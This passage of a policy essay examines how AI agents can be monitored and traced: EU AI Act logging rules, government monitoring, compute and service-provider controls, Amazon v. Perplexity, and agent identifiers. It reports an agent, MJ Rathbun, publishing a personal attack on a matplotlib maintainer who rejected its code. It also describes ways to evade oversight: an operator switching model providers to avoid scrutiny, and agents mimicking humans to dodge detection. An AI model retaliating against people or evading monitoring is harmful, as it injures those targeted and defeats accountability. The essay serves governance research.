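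None of the three measures would have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police. That would take a duty to report, or a company that chose to report faster. Outsiders also still depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish. Rijo points out that its October report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody else can work out how often such incidents happen.

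### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. This would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that books holidays. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it at work. "Visibility into AI Agents" would call that organisation the user.

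- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
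- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, again for logs under their control.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Companies need to check whether the delay has taken effect before relying on the original dates.

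Keeping transcripts for six months would have been enough for the Philadelphia tip, which took Anthropic 72 days to find, but those from the January break-in would have been deleted before August. The hiring example is harder still, because a slight bias may take years to show. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose could justify keeping hiring records longer, but a company that wants to save money or limit its exposure has a reason to treat six months as the norm. Data protection law also gives companies a reason to delete records.

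### What governments could do with the information

The Act's logs stay with companies unless an authority asks for them, so they don't by themselves give a government an overall view. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should collect and connect information about AI in use. It distinguishes between how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, which could mean that discrimination complaints against different employers have a common cause.

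Stein and colleagues recommend that governments start with incident reports and trace them back to how people used the system. They also recommend setting up channels for getting data from companies, requesting a few specific figures while hiring people who can analyse them, and supporting technical tools such as agent identifiers and logs. The suggested figures include the amount of AI use by industry and region, the purposes of requests, how often applications use tools such as a web browser, and how many minutes a month a model is unavailable. Downtime matters more as people come to rely on a system, and Britain's financial regulator already monitors it for payment companies such as Visa.

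Most of these figures are aggregates, so they raise fewer privacy problems than raw logs. They can still be commercially sensitive, because competitors may be able to use data on AI use by industry to find gaps in the market. Voluntary requests are quicker to arrange than new laws, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. Stein and colleagues point to a British law that lets the national statistics office make businesses answer its surveys, and note that the AI Act already requires companies to report some information after a product's release, including serious incidents.

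The case for monitoring and logging AI agents rests mainly on experience in other industries. American regulators combine data on a drug's effects across the population with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Stein and colleagues say that such monitoring has been "at least partly effective", and more so where it leads to corrective action.

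The analogy is weaker for agents that change every few months, because companies may replace a system before a regulator finishes analyzing it. National totals are enough to show that an industry relies heavily on agents, but tracing a particular harm to a particular use will often take individual records, which is in tension with the limits on access that Chan and colleagues propose. A government could reasonably collect the totals routinely and request the records only after an incident, provided someone has kept them.

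## Agents without a deployer: compute providers, service providers and the risk of concentrated power

The three measures rely mainly on deployers, and some agents have no deployer. If the traveller downloads a model and runs the flight-booking agent at home, no company can inspect the payment request before the agent sends it, and only the traveller decides whether to keep a record.

"Visibility into AI Agents" uses the term "decentralised deployment" for cases where people run downloadable systems on rented or private hardware. The term also covers agents that people build from several deployers' systems, where no single deployer handles enough of the work to have a reason to monitor it. Someone could choose either approach to hide from the authorities.

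### How much deployers still cover

In early 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, largely because the most capable models were available only through them. Downloadable models were far behind at the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged models' scores on four tests, scaling each test so that the best result at the time equaled 100. The downloadable Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

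Open-weight models, which anybody can download, now trail closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

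The most capable models are therefore still available only through deployers, and companies may have stronger ones that they haven't released. But deployers' control over the best models is less reassuring than it was in 2024. A scammer only needs a model that is good enough for the scam, and a model that no company controls can now do roughly what the best public agent could do in early September.

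The other reason to expect deployers to matter was convenience, which has held up better. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Most people who want to use such a model will probably pay a company to run it, and that company is then a deployer.

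An agent can also run at home while its model runs elsewhere. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a free agent program that many users install on a small Mac and leave on all day. If the program uses a company's model, the company sees the requests sent to it, but the user controls the program and can send the next request to a competitor.

### What a cloud company can notice

Where there is no deployer, Chan and colleagues first consider using compute providers for visibility. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of hardware, and renting it is often cheaper than buying it. A cloud company could notice an unusually large deployment, work out whether it consists of agents, and ask the customer to prove that it uses visibility measures such as identifiers or logs. The paper focuses on large deployments because they could multiply one user's impact many times.

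It is difficult for a cloud company to tell whether a customer is running agents, because heavy use of hardware could equally mean a popular chatbot or a scientific simulation. To tell them apart, the company might have to look more closely at the customer's work, which raises a privacy problem. A customer could also divide the agents among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a large deployment.

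Banks have to verify who their customers are. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar "know your customer" scheme for compute providers, and Heim later co-supervised "Visibility into AI Agents". Such a scheme could help investigators identify who rented a machine, but not what the machine had done.

None of this covers a single agent on a cheap rented server, or any number of agents on hardware that their user owns. Large deployments may well be the ones that matter for a financial crash or a flood of fake accounts, but one agent is enough to harass someone.

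### Letting in only agents that meet conditions

Even an agent running on a home computer has to contact a bank to make a payment. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that service providers could require visibility measures as a condition of access. A bank might admit only agents with identifiers from certain trusted deployers, and the identifier might confirm that the agent has permission to move money.

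"Visibility into AI Agents" raises the objection that an agent can avoid the interface for agents and use the ordinary website as a person would, and it offers three replies.

One is better detection, along the lines of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. This looks weak, since *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) already describes CAPTCHAs as unreliable. The paper mentions speed as another clue, because a visitor who clicks faster than people normally do could face closer monitoring, but an agent can slow down to avoid this.

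Another response is to require proof of human identity for high-risk actions. This is harder to evade, though agents might forge identity documents or use stolen ones, and honest people would have to reveal more about themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways people could prove they are human without revealing who they are. Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't stop a real person from passing the check and then handing the session to an agent.

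The last reply is that many users will choose interfaces built for agents anyway, because these can be simpler and more reliable than pages built for people, and websites can allow more requests through them. In 2025 Chan, Wei and colleagues warned that this advantage might not last, because agents then had difficulty with human interfaces but could soon master them. Convenience also won't keep users on the agent interface if the website bans their agents.

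### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon made that decision about Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to send the User-Agent text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

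Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside.

The outcome of the appeal depended on which computer contacts Amazon. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

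The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise people merely for using an AI browser.

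The ruling is narrow. The court said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds and sent the case back to the district court. The outcome might also differ for an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers. This gives developers a reason to route requests through the user's device, which probably makes the requests look more like a person's.

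Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, which could matter a great deal in practice. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the same appeals court, but the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended in a judgment for LinkedIn, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Civil-liberties groups had supported Perplexity's appeal. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, argued that the district court's reading would give companies "veto power" over how people use public web pages, and might let a website forbid password managers or screen readers for blind users. The reading could also deter research that companies dislike. Journalists at ProPublica, for example, used automated tools to show that Amazon's pricing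 algorithm hid the best deals from many customers, and academics used them to study racial discrimination on Airbnb.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a separate brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, called the ruling a win for user control, journalism and research.

There is a reasonable case for Amazon too. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has stated its wishes so clearly. Websites need some power to exclude visitors to stop attacks. Amazon also alleged that Comet passed information from its pages to Perplexity's servers. But Goldman expects website owners to claim more power than they need. He also points out that users may be responsible for the access if Perplexity isn't.

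Amazon wanted the Assistant to carry an identifier mainly so that it could keep the Assistant out. This is a problem for agent identifiers, because few developers will volunteer information that gets their product banned. A rule that made agents identify themselves would be easier to defend if it also limited a shop's freedom to turn away a competitor's agent, but that question was not before the Ninth Circuit. For now, a service provider that wants to impose conditions on agents like Comet has to rely mostly on contracts and its own technical defences.

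### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Contracts are of little use against someone who can't be identified. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes such a case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting tool for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking his character.

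The programmer Willison (2026) examined the account separately and also concluded that it was running on OpenClaw. It is less certain that the attack was the agent's own idea. Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the post eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. Shambaugh accepts that either explanation is possible.

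Shambaugh already knew that an agent was involved. He wanted to know who was running it, so an identifier showing only that an agent was involved would not have helped. He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove ownership by posting a secret key from one of the agent's accounts.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to a later post by Shambaugh that the Longterm Wiki reproduces in part. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and left it running for six days after the attack.

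Several companies could probably have helped to identify this person:

- **GitHub** hosted the agent's account, and presumably had an email address and connection records for it.
- **The model companies** presumably had customer accounts for the operator. The one whose model wrote the post could have connected the text to an account, if it had kept the request.
- **A cloud company** would have had a paying customer, if the virtual machine was on rented hardware. But a single agent would never have stood out as a large deployment.

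Shambaugh writes of "zero traceability", which is true of what he could find out himself, but a court might have been able to order these companies to hand over their records. That would have required a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, and the relevant records might no longer have existed. If the operator had run a downloaded model at home, the model companies would have had no records of its use.

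Shambaugh wants rules for identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. GitHub seems best placed to act, because it could ask for a verified owner before an agent opens an account. But the attack appeared on a blog, and a rule covering every blog would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Surveillance and approved deployers

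Chan et al. warn that because a few compute providers dominate the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. The providers could infer sensitive facts about those customers, and weak security could expose the same facts to attackers.

Conditions on access carry a different risk. If banks and shops admit only agents from approved deployers, people will have to use those deployers even if they dislike the terms. These deployers might keep excessive logs, at a government's request or for their own purposes. Their agents might also work badly in languages with little training data. If most people depended on the same few deployers, a failure at one would affect far more of the economy.

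Losing access can harm an individual. In *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026), the plaintiff says Meta shut down his accounts because it had detected his AI. This is only his version of events. A wider system of approved agents would give many more companies reason to make such decisions, and some of those decisions would be mistakes.

To reduce these risks, Chan and colleagues mainly suggest starting with voluntary standards. Websites and developers could find out where identifiers are useful before any government requires them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users would ignore the standards.

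"Visibility into AI Agents" also calls for letting people who run their own agents get identifiers without going through a deployer. The scheme would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free, automatic certificates to websites and helped make secure connections normal. Open-source software could add an identifier to such an agent, and an independent body could certify it. This would do a lot to prevent lock-in, provided banks and shops accepted the certificates.

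It would do less to establish trust, because an agent with a valid identifier can still misbehave. Certifying good behaviour takes more work, and the certifier may not do that work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

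Another option is to require identifiers only where the stakes are high, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, or only from businesses above a certain size. This would exempt most private use. It would also have exempted MJ Rathbun, which may be an acceptable drawback.

Finally, courts could consider visibility measures when deciding how far users are liable for harm their agents cause. American health-privacy law already does something similar by allowing smaller fines for companies that follow recognised practices. Nobody would lose access to a service for lacking an identifier. The incentive would work best on people who expect to be found, such as businesses, and would have little effect on anonymous operators.

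### Who should build the infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which shares four authors with the 2024 paper, places these proposals in a larger programme. It uses "agent infrastructure" to mean shared systems outside the agents themselves that affect how they deal with the world. In road safety, the equivalent would be traffic lights and speed cameras, as opposed to driving lessons. Chan and colleagues give this infrastructure three functions:

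- **Attribution** connects actions and other information to an agent, its user or someone else. It includes agent IDs, certificates and "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company.
- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. For example, a website could give agents a separate channel and close it in an emergency while people continued to use the site.
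- **Response** deals with harm once it occurs, through incident reports and ways of undoing an agent's actions.

Identity binding bears most directly on the Shambaugh case. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim, so the agent wouldn't have to display it. Shambaugh could then have pursued the operator without exposing every other OpenClaw user's identity. But an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas an undo function helps even if few others have one. Undoing also has limits, since deleting the post would not have changed the minds of people who had already read it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

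*What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* (Chan) proposes a fairly small role for governments. Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure because it makes their products more useful. People want agents that they can control and that websites will accept. Chan sees only one clear need for government, which is to provide access to official systems for verifying identity documents, so that an agent can prove whom it represents. Otherwise, governments should mostly monitor whether private systems are secure, compatible with one another and fair to all agents, and step in if they aren't.

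Amazon's ban on Perplexity looks like an early case of that kind of monitoring, as Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Chan also expects companies to do too little about risks that spread across the economy, because customers rarely choose a product for how well it limits those risks. American regulators standardised the rules for halting share trading in a crisis only after the 1987 crash.

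The same reasoning applies to much smaller harms. Shambaugh did not choose the agent that attacked him, so he could not have avoided the harm by choosing a safer product. Markets may well supply tools that help users control their agents, but tools that protect everyone else from those users seem much more likely to need government intervention.
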